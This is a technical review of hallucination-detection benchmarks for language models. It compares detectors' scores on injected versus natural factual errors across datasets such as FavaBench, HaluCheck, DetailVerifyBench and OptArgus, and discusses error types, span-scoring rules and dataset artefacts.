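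They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all cut-offs. On FavaBench, their best method scored 48.5, slightly above SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method based on the same idea, which scored 46.9. Random guessing would score 21.7, because 21.7% of the sentences contain an error. On a set of biographies written by GPT-3, the two methods scored 92.5 and 93.6, but random guessing would score 73, because 73% of those sentences were wrong.

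## What does a score for each error type tell you?

FavaBench has too few errors of the rarer types to show reliably how well a detector finds them. If a test contains ten relation errors and a detector catches five, its true recall could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. With 500 relation errors, a measured recall of 50% would be accurate to within about four points. Relation errors are so rare in ChatGPT's answers that annotators would have to find more than 10,000 errors of all types to collect 500 relation errors, but an injector can write 500 on request.

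### What the builder controls

Balance has to be planned, because even a large dataset can have too few examples of some error types. *HalluScope* (2026), a dataset for models that handle images as well as text, has 141,156 marked errors of 12 types in its training set, but they are spread unevenly across the types. The paper attributes low scores on rare types, such as misunderstanding the question, to this imbalance.

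A builder can also put exactly one error in each text, as *OptArgus* does for its 83 types, so that every hit or miss belongs to one type. If a text contains three errors of different types and the detector flags it, nobody knows which error caused the flag.

The correct original is also useful for checking a detector's hits. A detector that flags both the altered passage and its original has not found the error, even though its flag on the altered passage counts as a hit.

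Builders can also set how hard an error is to detect, which can matter more than its type. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested systems on altered financial figures. The systems caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. Both are wrong numbers, but the percentages had changed enough to look implausible, while the dollar amounts had changed by 12.8%, which is believable for a large company.

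### HaluCheck

Qiu and colleagues used most of these options in HaluCheck, which has 42,980 items in English and Chinese:

| Part | English | Chinese | What the injector did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered real text | 18,024 | 8,922 | Changed facts in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions |
| Invented entities | 500 | 500 | Wrote encyclopedia-style texts about things that do not exist |
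| Agent transcripts | 6,743 | 8,291 | Changed one step in the record of a model carrying out a task with tools |

To choose realistic errors, they first measured which kinds of words models get wrong when describing people and other entities. Numbers and dates had especially high error rates. They then chose three error patterns for text: giving one entity another's attributes, changing a number or date, and inventing a detail.

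Three open models from different developers inserted the errors. All three then scored every result, and only items that all of them rated highly were kept. Human checkers reviewed 100 items from each subset and judged about 98% of the text alterations valid, compared with 92% for English agent transcripts and 84% for Chinese ones.

The altered real text comes in three tiers of difficulty:

| Tier | Example of the changes |
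|---|---|
| Obvious | An Israeli music duo formed in 2010 becomes a Norwegian one formed in 1985. |
| Moderate | An Indian actress who joined season 16 of a reality show becomes a Bangladeshi one who joined season 13. |
| Subtle | A song written in 1941 that ran for 29 weeks becomes one written in 1942 that ran for 28. |

Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models, from Qwen3-8B up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none from the GPT-6 family. The models had no documents to check against in the main test, so the text scores largely reflect what they remembered. They could also answer "uncertain", which earned half a point. These are some of the results on English text, half of it altered:

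| Model | Accuracy | Answered "uncertain" | Correct when it gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.5% | 15.6% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 0.3% | 54% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best in Chinese, with 84.4%, and most of the other models scored between 50% and 70%. The last column is calculated from the first two and ranks the models differently. GPT-5 Mini was right more often than GPT-5.4 when it gave a definite answer, but it gave one for fewer than half of the texts. A program that always answered "uncertain" would get 50%.

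### Why the subtle errors were not the hardest

On average, the 14 models flagged 87.5% of the passages with obvious errors, 76.7% of those with moderate errors and 81.6% of those with subtle errors. Recall therefore did not fall steadily as the errors became subtler.

The number of errors per passage may explain this. For some subtle passages, the injector added an invented detail to text that it had already altered. The subtle example about the song has six changes in all, while the obvious one about the duo has three. A detector needs to catch only one error to flag a passage. Suppose it catches each obvious error half the time and each subtle error a quarter of the time, independently. It would flag 87.5% of passages with three obvious errors and 82% of passages with six subtle ones. The passage scores would differ by only about five percentage points, even though the detector catches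 obvious errors twice as often as subtle ones.

Qiu and colleagues do not report the text results separately for each pattern, so HaluCheck can't yet show whether models detect a wrong number more easily than an invented detail.

### Locating and correcting the errors

Marking the exact words that were wrong was harder than flagging the passage. A second model judged whether each span the detector marked referred to the same mistake as the label. On English text, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a span F1 of 73.0, GPT-5.4 had 42.9 and Llama 3.3 70B had 25.3. False alarms on correct passages also lower this score.

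The correction rate covers only the errors that a model located. It was 86.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63.8% for GPT-5.4 and 40.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. A model that found only one easy error and fixed it would score 100%, so the rate means little without the span score.

Subtle passages had the highest correction rate of the three tiers, at 81.7%, perhaps because the right way to correct an invented detail is to delete it, which doesn't require knowing the true fact.

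Qiu and colleagues gave five Qwen3 models web search, and the models got better at detecting, locating and correcting errors. Search generally helped more than letting the models reason first.

### Invented entities and the answer "uncertain"

All the texts about invented entities are false, so this part of HaluCheck measures only recall. "Uncertain" again counts as half:

recall = (texts flagged + ½ × texts answered "uncertain") / all texts

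The printed recall can therefore be split into its parts. These are results for English:

| Model | Recall | Flagged | "Uncertain" | Accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 96.7% | 93.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 94.8% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9% | 57.8% | 42.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.0% | 8.0% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% | 6.8% | 93.2% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 have poor recall here, but neither accepted any invented entities. They nearly always answered that they did not know. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are better at recognising the limits of their knowledge.

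The prompt may also have made this more likely. Its worked example of an "uncertain" answer is a sentence about an obscure regional novelist winning an obscure literary prize, much like the texts in this part of the test. A model that followed the example and answered "uncertain" would get half marks.

High recall isn't good evidence of skill either, because there are no correct texts for a detector to flag by mistake. A program that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%. Qwen3-8B came close to that, but it was right only 54% of the time on the mixture of altered and correct text. GPT-5 Mini answered "uncertain" on more than half of that mixture, so it was not simply flagging everything.

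### Errors in agent transcripts

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a search engine. A mistake in one step can carry over into later ones. For example, a user asks for a flight from London to Paris, but the agent searches for flights to Berlin and then presents the result as a flight to Paris. The detector has to determine whether the transcript contains an error and, if so, identify the step where it began.

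| Error | What goes wrong | Transcripts flagged | First wrong step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent misreports what a tool returned. | 83.9% | 51.6% |
| Tool use | It calls the wrong tool or gives it the wrong input. | 82.4% | 51.4% |
| Planning | It acts on an assumption that nothing supports. | 73.3% | 45.5% |

The last column counts only transcripts that the model had correctly flagged. In these, subtler errors were harder to locate, roughly as designed. Models found the first wrong step in 56.0% of the obvious cases, 47.2% of the moderate ones and 45.4% of the subtle ones.

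The models' accuracy was low despite their respectable recall. The best model reached 72.4% accuracy in English and 64.6% in Chinese, and 12 of the 14 models scored between 45% and 53% in Chinese, about the same as guessing. High recall with such low accuracy means that the models also flagged many correct transcripts. Recall for each error type doesn't measure this, because a false alarm on a correct transcript belongs to no type.

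Qiu and colleagues also compared the models' scores on HaluCheck with their scores on natural errors. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For accuracy, the correlation was 0.95 on English text and 0.87 on Chinese text, but only 0.17 on English agent transcripts. Models therefore rank in much the same order on the text part of HaluCheck as on natural errors, although their scores could still be higher on one than the other.

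### Naming a type is a different task from finding an error

Two datasets have results for entity, relation and sentence errors, but in their tests the detector receives both the original and the altered text and only has to name the type of error. A low score for a type therefore doesn't mean the detector overlooked those errors.

For HalluVerse25, Abdaljalil and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 pick out factual sentences. GPT-4 then inserted an error of a randomly chosen type into each sentence. Two native speakers per language labelled each pair of original and altered sentences without seeing the intended type, and pairs with bad grammar or no real error were removed. This left 1,310 English, 828 Arabic and 978 Turkish pairs.

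Many of the sentence errors are absurd. One original sentence says that a companion of Muhammad had a brother and at least two wives in Muhammad's lifetime. In the altered version, he won a Nobel Prize for Physics in that period. One of the three worked examples of an entity error in the injector's instructions is also flawed, because its "original" text has Neil Armstrong landing on Mars.

In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) added Hindi and replaced the biographies with answers to questions and summaries of dialogues. They machine-translated the English texts and had native speakers check the translations. Two annotators again labelled each item, with kappas from 0.74 in Hindi to 0.83 in English. Relation edits in Hindi and Turkish were often ungrammatical, so those languages have fewer relation errors.

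The table shows how often models named the type correctly in English, in the order entity / relation / sentence:

| Model | HalluVerse25 | Halluverse-M3, answers | Halluverse-M3, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 / 94.6 / 51.6 | 96.1 / 86.7 / 74.4 | 90.1 / 79.0 / 67.6 |
| Phi-4 | 94.1 / 95.4 / 20.4 | 90.2 / 78.6 / 65.1 | 84.1 / 70.4 / 57.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 93.9 / 95.4 / 2.4 | 88.9 / 77.1 / 62.7 | 81.0 / 69.0 / 55.2 |

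In Halluverse-M3, every model did best on entity errors and worst on sentence errors, in all four languages and both tasks. GPT-4o scored highest overall, but it had also inserted the errors, which may have helped it recognise them.

PaLM 2 labeled only 2.4% of the sentence errors in HalluVerse25 correctly, but it is unlikely to have missed an error as obvious as a Nobel Prize in the seventh century. GPT-4o often labeled sentence errors as entity errors, which is understandable when a new claim also introduces new names. The score mainly shows how a model distinguishes between these two error types.

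That line also changed between the datasets. HalluVerse25's annotators learned to label a wrong year of birth as an entity error. Halluverse-M3 formally defines dates and quantities as attributes of a statement, and it counts a statement with the right entities but a wrong attribute as a relation error. It defines a sentence error as any claim that matches nothing in the original. The change in definitions may explain part of PaLM 2's rise from 2.4% to 62.7%, though the texts changed as well.

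### Re-weighting by type

Scores for each type make it possible to predict a total for a different mix of errors. If n_t is the share of natural errors that belong to type t, and r_t is the detector's recall for that type, then:

expected recall = Σ_t n_t × r_t

Mishra and colleagues published everything needed to try this on the FAVA model. Here are its recalls on ChatGPT's answers, weighted first by the mix of types in the FAVA training set and then by the mix in ChatGPT's own errors:

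| Type | Recall | Training share | Natural share | Recall × training share | Recall × natural share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 55.2 | 21.2% | 42.7% | 11.7 | 23.6 |
| Relation | 33.3 | 19.9% | 4.7% | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Contradictory | 75.0 | 15.3% | 18.9% | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| Invented | 50.0 | 14.6% | 14.2% | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Subjective | 66.7 | 14.1% | 9.9% | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Unverifiable | 42.9 | 14.9% | 9.6% | 6.4 | 4.1 |
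| **Total (before rounding)** | | | | **52.9** | **57.1** |

The natural mix raises expected recall by 4.2 points, mainly because it has more entity errors and fewer relation errors, which FAVA finds less often. On Llama 2 70B's answers, expected recall rises from 44.0 to 47.8. With the conflicting natural shares in Mishra and colleagues' appendix, expected recall is 53.2 and 48.7, so the conclusion is the same with either set of shares. The estimates are also close to the overall recalls the paper reports, 55.5 and 46.8.

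Changing the mix of error types has only a small effect on total recall. Matching the training mix to ChatGPT's would move about 25% of the errors to another type. FAVA's recall ranges from 33.3 to 75.0 across types, a span of 41.7 points, so even if all of those errors moved from the type with the lowest recall to the type with the highest, the total would change by about 10 points at most. If a detector with similar recalls scored 30 points higher on injected errors than on natural ones, the mix of types alone could not explain the gap.

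For other detectors, the mix of error types can change the overall score a lot. PaLM 2 scores 58.9% overall on the English part of HalluVerse25, where sentence errors make up 39% of the data. If they made up only 15%, its overall score would be about 81%.

For FAVA, the uncertainty in the recall for each error type is a bigger problem than the mix of types. Its 50% recall for invented statements may come from finding one sentence out of two. If it had found neither, the estimate for the natural mix would be 7.1 points lower, a larger change than re-weighting makes. The formula also works only for recall, not precision.

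### When the recalls do not carry over

Re-weighting assumes that a detector has the same recall on injected and natural errors of the same type. The calculation above uses FAVA's recalls on natural errors, so it isolates the effect of the mix of error types. Someone with only injected data would have to measure recall on injected errors and hope that it holds for natural ones.

A detector's recall on one error type can depend on which model inserted the errors. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark on Korean finance, used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to insert errors. For most types, detectors' recall differed by no more than 10 points between the two models, but the difference was much larger for irrelevant answers.

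Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. They tested a GPT-6 model and five cheaper models that pick a verdict from a fixed list instead of writing text. They used two test sets, FavaBench and the HAD project's HADTest. In HADTest, GPT-4o had inserted a single factual error into each faulty response. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faulty texts and the accuracy on the rest.

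On HADTest, where the errors were injected, all six models scored 12 to 18 points higher on fabricated claims than on contradictions of known facts. On FavaBench, where the errors occurred naturally, there was no consistent gap. For one model, pplx, the gap was 17.9 points on HADTest (95% interval 13.2 to 22.9) and −1.4 on FavaBench (−8.5 to 5.3).

The gap between the types differed between the two sets, so accuracy on at least one type did not carry over from one set to the other. Someone who used HADTest to decide which natural errors need the most attention would have picked contradictions, but the FavaBench results don't support that choice. The two sets also differ in their texts and in how often models raise false alarms, so the comparison doesn't prove that injection caused the difference.

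### How span scoring changes the result

Scores for locating errors depend on how much credit a partly correct span earns. Suppose the label marks "June 12, 1987" as Messi's wrong birthday and a detector marks only "12":

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact match: both ends must agree | 0 |
| Character IoU: characters both marked, divided by characters either marked | 0.15 |
| Character F1 | 0.27 |
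| Word F1 | 0.50 |
| Any overlap counts as a match | 1.00 |
| Sentence F1 | 1.00 |

The detector has found the error in every row. Lin and colleagues report both exact and overlap scores for this reason. The choice between IoU and F1 matters less. As Huang and Lane point out, the two always rise and fall together when computed over the same units (F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) for a single text), so they should rank detectors similarly.

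Belikova and Rykov measured how much the rule matters on real annotations, using 154 English texts from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps each annotator's spans separately. They treated one annotator's spans as a prediction and scored them against two references built from the other annotators' spans. The narrow reference contained the characters that a majority of the others marked, and the broad one contained every character that any of them marked.

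| Metric | Narrow reference | Broad reference | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.014 |
| CLEval-1D | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

DetEval-1D and CLEval-1D are adapted from metrics for finding text in images. DetEval-1D generally requires a prediction to cover at least 80% of the marked span, while CLEval-1D gives credit for each character covered. Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which accepts any prediction that lies wholly inside a marked span, because a narrower span may be just as reasonable.

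With the broad reference, the same human annotations score from 0.071 to 0.750. The last column shows the weakness of Span Coverage F1, which would give a perfect score to a program that marked a single character in every faulty span. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting this score together with a measure of overlap.

HaluCheck's scores also depend on the matching rule. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the judging model with a program that accepted any overlap as a match, the average span F1 rose from 36.8 to 44.4, but the models' ranking stayed nearly the same.

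The scoring rule can also make one type of error look harder than another. If a detector marks a one-word entity error plus two extra words, its word F1 is 0.50. With the same two extra words around a 20-word invented sentence, it is 0.95. Under exact matching both score zero, and a long span offers more ways to miss a boundary. An injector's record shows which words changed, but that doesn't settle which boundary is right. If only part of a date was changed, a careful reader might reasonably mark the whole date.

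## Are injected errors easier to find than natural ones?

In the most direct comparison, injected errors were far easier to find. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on both kinds of error in descriptions of the same 1,000 images. Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview had an F1 of 0.64 on the injected errors and 0.10 on the natural ones. Other studies found smaller gaps, and in some the natural errors were easier to find.

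### Two sets of errors for the same images

The images are screenshots, nature photographs, charts, film frames and posters, 200 of each. For the natural set, Gemini-3-Pro described every image in about 200 words. Annotators corrected its factual errors and kept the rest of its wording, and a program marked the words they had changed, which gave 1,724 errors. Any batch of annotations that fell below a 97% standard went back for revision.

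The corrected descriptions then served as seed passages for the injected set. Gemini-3-Flash, a smaller Google model, changed details such as colours, numbers and positions. GPT-5.2 read each altered description without seeing the image and tried to find the errors. A program removed the errors it found and passed GPT-5.2's reasons back to Gemini-3-Flash, which tried again. Wang and colleagues used two rounds of this method, called adversarial insertion, which keeps only the errors that get past a detector.

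In the test itself, models saw the image as well as the description. They had to copy out the description and put tags around the wrong words. These are some of the results, scored on tokens:

| Model | Natural: recall | Natural: F1 | Injected: recall | Injected: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
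| GPT-5.4 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| MiMo-v2-pro | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

### How much of the gap comes from the comparison itself

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap. GPT-5.4's precision and recall on injected errors, 0.43 and 0.61, would give an F1 of 0.50, but the reported F1 is 0.45, so the scores seem to be averages over descriptions. About 37% of the natural descriptions contain no error, and these appear to count as zero. Seed2.0-pro, another tested model, has an overall recall of 0.12 on natural errors but 0.14 or higher on seven of the eight error types, so something other than missed errors must be lowering the overall figure.

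If error-free descriptions count as zero, even a perfect detector could score only 0.63 on the natural set. Dividing by 0.63 raises Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's F1 from 0.10 to 0.16 and GPT-5.4's from 0.07 to 0.11. Each is still a quarter of that model's score on injected errors.

Natural errors may also be rarer per description, but that would lower only precision, and recall fell about as steeply as F1.

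The two sets also contain different types of error. Only eight natural errors concern the overall scene and one concerns the camera angle, compared with 86 and 92 injected ones. In the natural set, film frames and posters have mostly errors about where things are. This can't explain the gap either, because Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's recall was much lower on natural errors of every type that can be compared:

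| Type | Natural | Injected |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Category of object | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Shape | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Material | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Position | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Text in the image | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Every figure in the natural column is lower than every figure in the injected column, so no mix of these eight types could close the gap.

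All the natural errors came from Gemini-3-Pro, so Gemini-3-Pro-Preview was in effect checking its own work and may well have misread the same images again. But GPT-5.4, from a different developer, also scored about six times as high on the injected errors as on the natural ones. The result is still limited because the only writer was a strong model. A weaker one would probably have made more obvious mistakes, which would have narrowed the gap.

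Claude Opus 4.6 and MiMo-v2-pro scored close to zero on both sets, so the small gaps between their scores on the two are weak evidence about which errors are easier. Oddly, Claude found 30% of the natural errors about text in the image but only 10% of the injected ones, while the other strong models found over 80% of the injected ones. Claude may have had trouble with the output format, which requires the model to reproduce 200 words exactly and add tags, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

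Models ranked in much the same order on injected and natural errors. The rank correlation for F1 was 0.856, where 1 means an identical order, and Wang and colleagues conclude that injected errors can substitute for natural ones when comparing models. Much of this agreement comes from the gap between weak and strong models. For the seven models that scored at least 0.08 on natural errors, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.37. That figure is uncertain because it is based on few models, with scores that differ by only a point or two, but it is a reason not to choose between two good detectors on injected errors alone.

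### Clues that give an injected error away

Adversarial insertion is a way of removing construction artefacts. Suppose an injector changes "three candles" to "five candles" but leaves "all three are lit" in the next sentence. A detector can catch the error without looking at the picture. Wang and colleagues measured how much such clues had helped by testing two models after each round of filtering:

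| Rounds of filtering | GPT-5.2: recall | GPT-5.2: F1 | Qwen3-VL-8B: recall | Qwen3-VL-8B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

Before filtering, GPT-5.2's F1 was 0.58 higher on injected errors than on natural ones. The first two rounds of filtering reduced this gap by 0.20, or about a third, and the third round changed nothing. GPT-5.2 did the filtering, so its score was bound to fall. But Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell almost as much, though it had no part in the filtering, and its gap shrank by about the same proportion.

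The remaining two thirds could still include clues that GPT-5.2 doesn't detect, such as slight differences in word choice. Running the detectors on the finished descriptions with the images hidden would show how many errors they can find from the text alone.

Errors can be far easier to find in datasets without a filter. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of an answer, including its length and number of negations, without giving it the question. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, the ChatGPT-made dataset, the classifier separated right answers from false ones with an AUC of 0.973, where chance is 0.5. The false answers averaged 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3. On MedHallu, a medical dataset with model-written false answers, the AUC was 0.821.

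HaluEval's problem has been known since its first year, when *Chainpoll* (2023) left the dataset out of its tests. A trivial method could tell its right answers from its false ones, and success at that would not carry over to natural errors. The answers differ in wording as well as length, since people wrote the right ones and a model wrote the false ones. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.966 for a classifier that uses only which words an answer contains. Datasets whose false answers are small edits of the right ones avoid the length problem.

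*The Illusion of Progress* found that natural wrong answers also tend to be longer, but in HaluEval the difference is so large that a detector can use length alone.

Such clues can also spread from one dataset to another. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods, many of which use a model's internal activity. On RAGTruth's natural errors, every method had an AUC between 0.43 and 0.57, about chance. On the HaluBench dataset, the two best methods reached about 0.91. *PARALLAX* treats HaluBench as free of construction artefacts, but Namjoo and colleagues found that 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come straight from HaluEval. The 0.91 may therefore partly reflect the length of the answers.

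A detector can also learn to recognise machine-written prose. In the synthetic data of *Lost in Speech* (2026), people wrote all the truthful articles and a language model wrote all the false ones. One detector flagged 35% of the truthful articles, but 100% after a model rewrote them without changing any facts. A second detector, trained on the same data, flagged 59% of the rewritten articles and 89% of the false ones, so it had learned to pick up some differences in truth as well as style.

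Human readers can't be relied on to notice clues like these. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which inserts bugs into computer code, asked experts to distinguish natural bugs from ones a model had inserted. It found no evidence that they could do so reliably, though a trained program still might.

The gap in difficulty between injected and natural errors also depends on who or what injects the errors. *FLAWS* (2025) inserts errors into scientific papers and discards those that are easy to find. After all its filters, 74% of the errors inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro remained, compared with 15% of GPT-5's. In the citation benchmark *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 scored 0.85 on fake references made by altering real ones and 0.66 on those generated by a language model.

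### Optimisation models

*OptArgus* also compares injected and natural errors in mathematical models for planning problems. A language model reads a problem described in words and writes the equations and the code to solve it. A typical error turns a rule that requires "exactly two" of something into one that allows "at most two".

Experts made 1,266 faulty copies of 484 correct solutions, each with one deliberate error. They wanted 30 examples of each of their 83 error types, but reached that number for only 35 types and could not make any clean examples for 25, so the injected set covers only part of the taxonomy. For the natural set, 13 language models attempted the same 484 problems, and experts found errors in 2,084 of the 6,292 attempts.

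The detector, also called OptArgus, divides the checking among several specialised prompts. On injected errors, its first finding belonged to the correct one of four broad families 76.7% of the time. On the natural set, its F1 for deciding whether a solution contained any error was 0.617. These scores measure different things, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

A rough conversion is possible, because the paper also gives the false-alarm rate on the 484 correct solutions. OptArgus flagged 14.7% of them, and it must have flagged at least 76.7% of the injected errors. If it had the same rates on the natural set, where 33% of the solutions are wrong, its F1 would be at least 0.74:

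| Detector | Flagged, of injected errors | Flagged, of correct solutions | F1 expected on natural set | Actual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptArgus | at least 76.7% | 14.7% | 0.74–0.87 | 0.617 |
| Single prompt | at least 72.3% | 51.7% | 0.52–0.66 | 0.521 |

The upper ends of the ranges assume that the detector flagged every injected error. OptArgus clearly did worse on the natural set than its controlled results would predict. It may have missed more errors, raised more false alarms on solutions written by language models, or both. The simpler detector, which uses a single prompt, may have done as well as its controlled results would predict.

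The mix of errors differs here too. Mistakes in the optimisation goal make up 21% of the injected errors but only 4% of the natural labels. One small model, Qwen3-4b, accounts for 397 of the 675 natural labels for faulty code, so the natural set partly reflects that model's weaknesses.

OptArgus beat the single prompt on both sets. When the researchers ran both detectors on a different language model, however, they scored almost the same on injected errors. The first finding was in the right family 71.6% of the time for OptArgus and 70.4% for the single prompt. On natural errors, average F1 over the four families was 0.507 for OptArgus and 0.412 for the single prompt. Someone with only the injected set might have concluded that OptArgus, the more complicated detector, wasn't worth using.

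### Cases where natural errors were easier

In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) found that whether injected errors are easier to find than natural ones depends on the detector. Their system receives arguments on both sides of a question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and writes a neutral summary of them. A summary counts as a hallucination if it contains an argument the system was not given.

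They call natural errors "organic" and injected ones "synthetic". To make a synthetic hallucination, they kept a correct summary unchanged and deleted one of the input arguments it covered, so that the summary contained an argument the input no longer supported. The same summary appears in the test as both a correct and a faulty example, so a detector can't use style or length to tell the two apart.

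They tested three detectors. The first counts how many words of the summary also occur in the arguments. The second, salience, estimates how strongly each word of the summary depended on the arguments. The third is a language model that they trained on synthetic errors only. These are the AUCs for hallucinations:

| Detector | Natural | Injected | Injected, with reworded arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
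| Word overlap | 0.840 | 0.772 | 0.680 |
| Salience | 0.808 | 0.736 | 0.708 |
| Trained classifier | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.977 |

The two methods without training were better at detecting natural hallucinations than injected ones. One possible reason is that a deleted argument shares its topic and many of its words with the remaining arguments, while a model that makes up an argument may use new words. Only the classifier was better at detecting injected errors, and it had been trained on errors made in the same way.

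The evidence may also have contained a clue for the classifier. Chang and colleagues trained their summary-writing model on examples with equal numbers of arguments for and against. If the test examples were balanced as well, deleting one argument would leave the sides uneven, and a trained classifier could learn to detect the imbalance.

The results were different for omissions, where a summary left out a supplied argument. All three detectors did better on injected omissions than on natural ones, as long as nobody had reworded the arguments.

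Chang and colleagues also left unclear cases out of the main natural set, such as a summary that changed "consensus" to "unanimity". The classifier's AUC on these cases was only 0.851, so including them would have widened its gap between injected and natural errors. The other two detectors still did better on the unclear cases than on the injected errors.

Natural errors were also easier in *DataTrace* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find the cause of a fault in a data-processing system. GPT-5 found the cause in 70% of its attempts on real incidents and 43% of its attempts on injected faults. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 45% and 19%. But there were only ten real incidents, and each model tried each one twice, so a few unusually easy incidents could have produced this result.

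How easy an error is to find can depend as much on its type as on whether it was injected. *HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector to find invented details in restored images. The detector's AUC was 0.91 on injected details that conflicted with the original measurement and 0.77 on injected details that were compatible with it, which is close to its AUC of 0.73 on real errors.

### High scores on FAVA's injected errors

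The highest scores on FAVA's error types come from injected errors. Tan and colleagues built FRED, which applies FAVA's method to questions about company finances. They started with answers that the accompanying document supported, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, insert errors of randomly chosen types, with more errors in longer answers.

A program corrected errors that had the wrong type label and removed "edits" that replaced a phrase with itself. It discarded examples with broken tags or untagged changes. The researchers had chosen their injector models partly to avoid losing examples this way. In a trial with ten examples, Llama 4 Maverick produced seven that could not be repaired, while each of the three chosen models produced one. About a third of the finished examples contain no error, to train the detector not to flag correct text.

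Tan and colleagues also trained Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, on FAVA's own training passages and tested it on others from the same dataset. They compared it with o3, an OpenAI model that had only a prompt. The table gives F1 scores as percentages:

| Type | Trained Phi-4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| Relation | 62.9 | 40.0 |
| Contradictory | 81.8 | 65.5 |
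| Invented | 93.6 | 72.5 |
| Subjective | 85.1 | 59.6 |
| Unverifiable | 90.3 | 69.4 |

The 93.6 for invented errors looks like a huge advance on the FAVA model, which scored 16.7 and 52.2 for the same type on two sets of FavaBench answers. But too many things differ between the tests:

- Phi-4 is newer than the FAVA model's Llama 2 base and has twice as many parameters.
- The same models inserted the errors in Phi-4's training and test passages, so any habits of theirs would help it.
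- FAVA's injected passages come with the reference that supports every correct statement. On FavaBench, a search has to find that reference.
- The printed recalls fit a test with 48 invented errors, while one of the FavaBench scores may rest on two.

The results by error type give a hint about the second point. o3 beat the trained model, Phi-4, on entity errors, which are short and have to be compared with the reference. Phi-4 led by more than 20 points on invented and unverifiable statements, which are often whole sentences written by GPT-4 and so have more room for a recognisable style. But Phi-4 was also better at relation errors, which are as short as entity errors, so learning FAVA's definitions may explain part of its lead.

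The results for correcting errors give a similar hint. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the edited passages, o3 scored 92.6 and Phi-4 85.1. Tan and colleagues suggest that o3 is better at checking facts but less consistent in following the output format. All of their tests used injected errors. Running the trained Phi-4 on FavaBench would show how its score changes on natural ones.

### Which explanations have support

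| Explanation for the gap | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| The text gives injected errors away. | Yes. Filtering removed about a third of the gap for two models. |
| The sets contain different types of error. | Partly. The gap remains within each type of image error. |
| Models overlook their own errors. | Partly. Models from other developers missed Gemini's errors too. |
| Natural errors occur where models are weakest. | Yes, but only for small models doing arithmetic. |
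| Natural errors are bound up with the text around them. | No. |

The fourth explanation fits the image results well. A good model describes easy details correctly, so most of its errors concern details that are hard to see or easy to assume. An injector changes easy and hard details alike. In one example of a natural error, Gemini-3-Pro's description of a Mac screenshot listed Safari among the icons at the bottom of the screen. Safari is normally there but was missing, and most of the models that checked the description did not detect the error.

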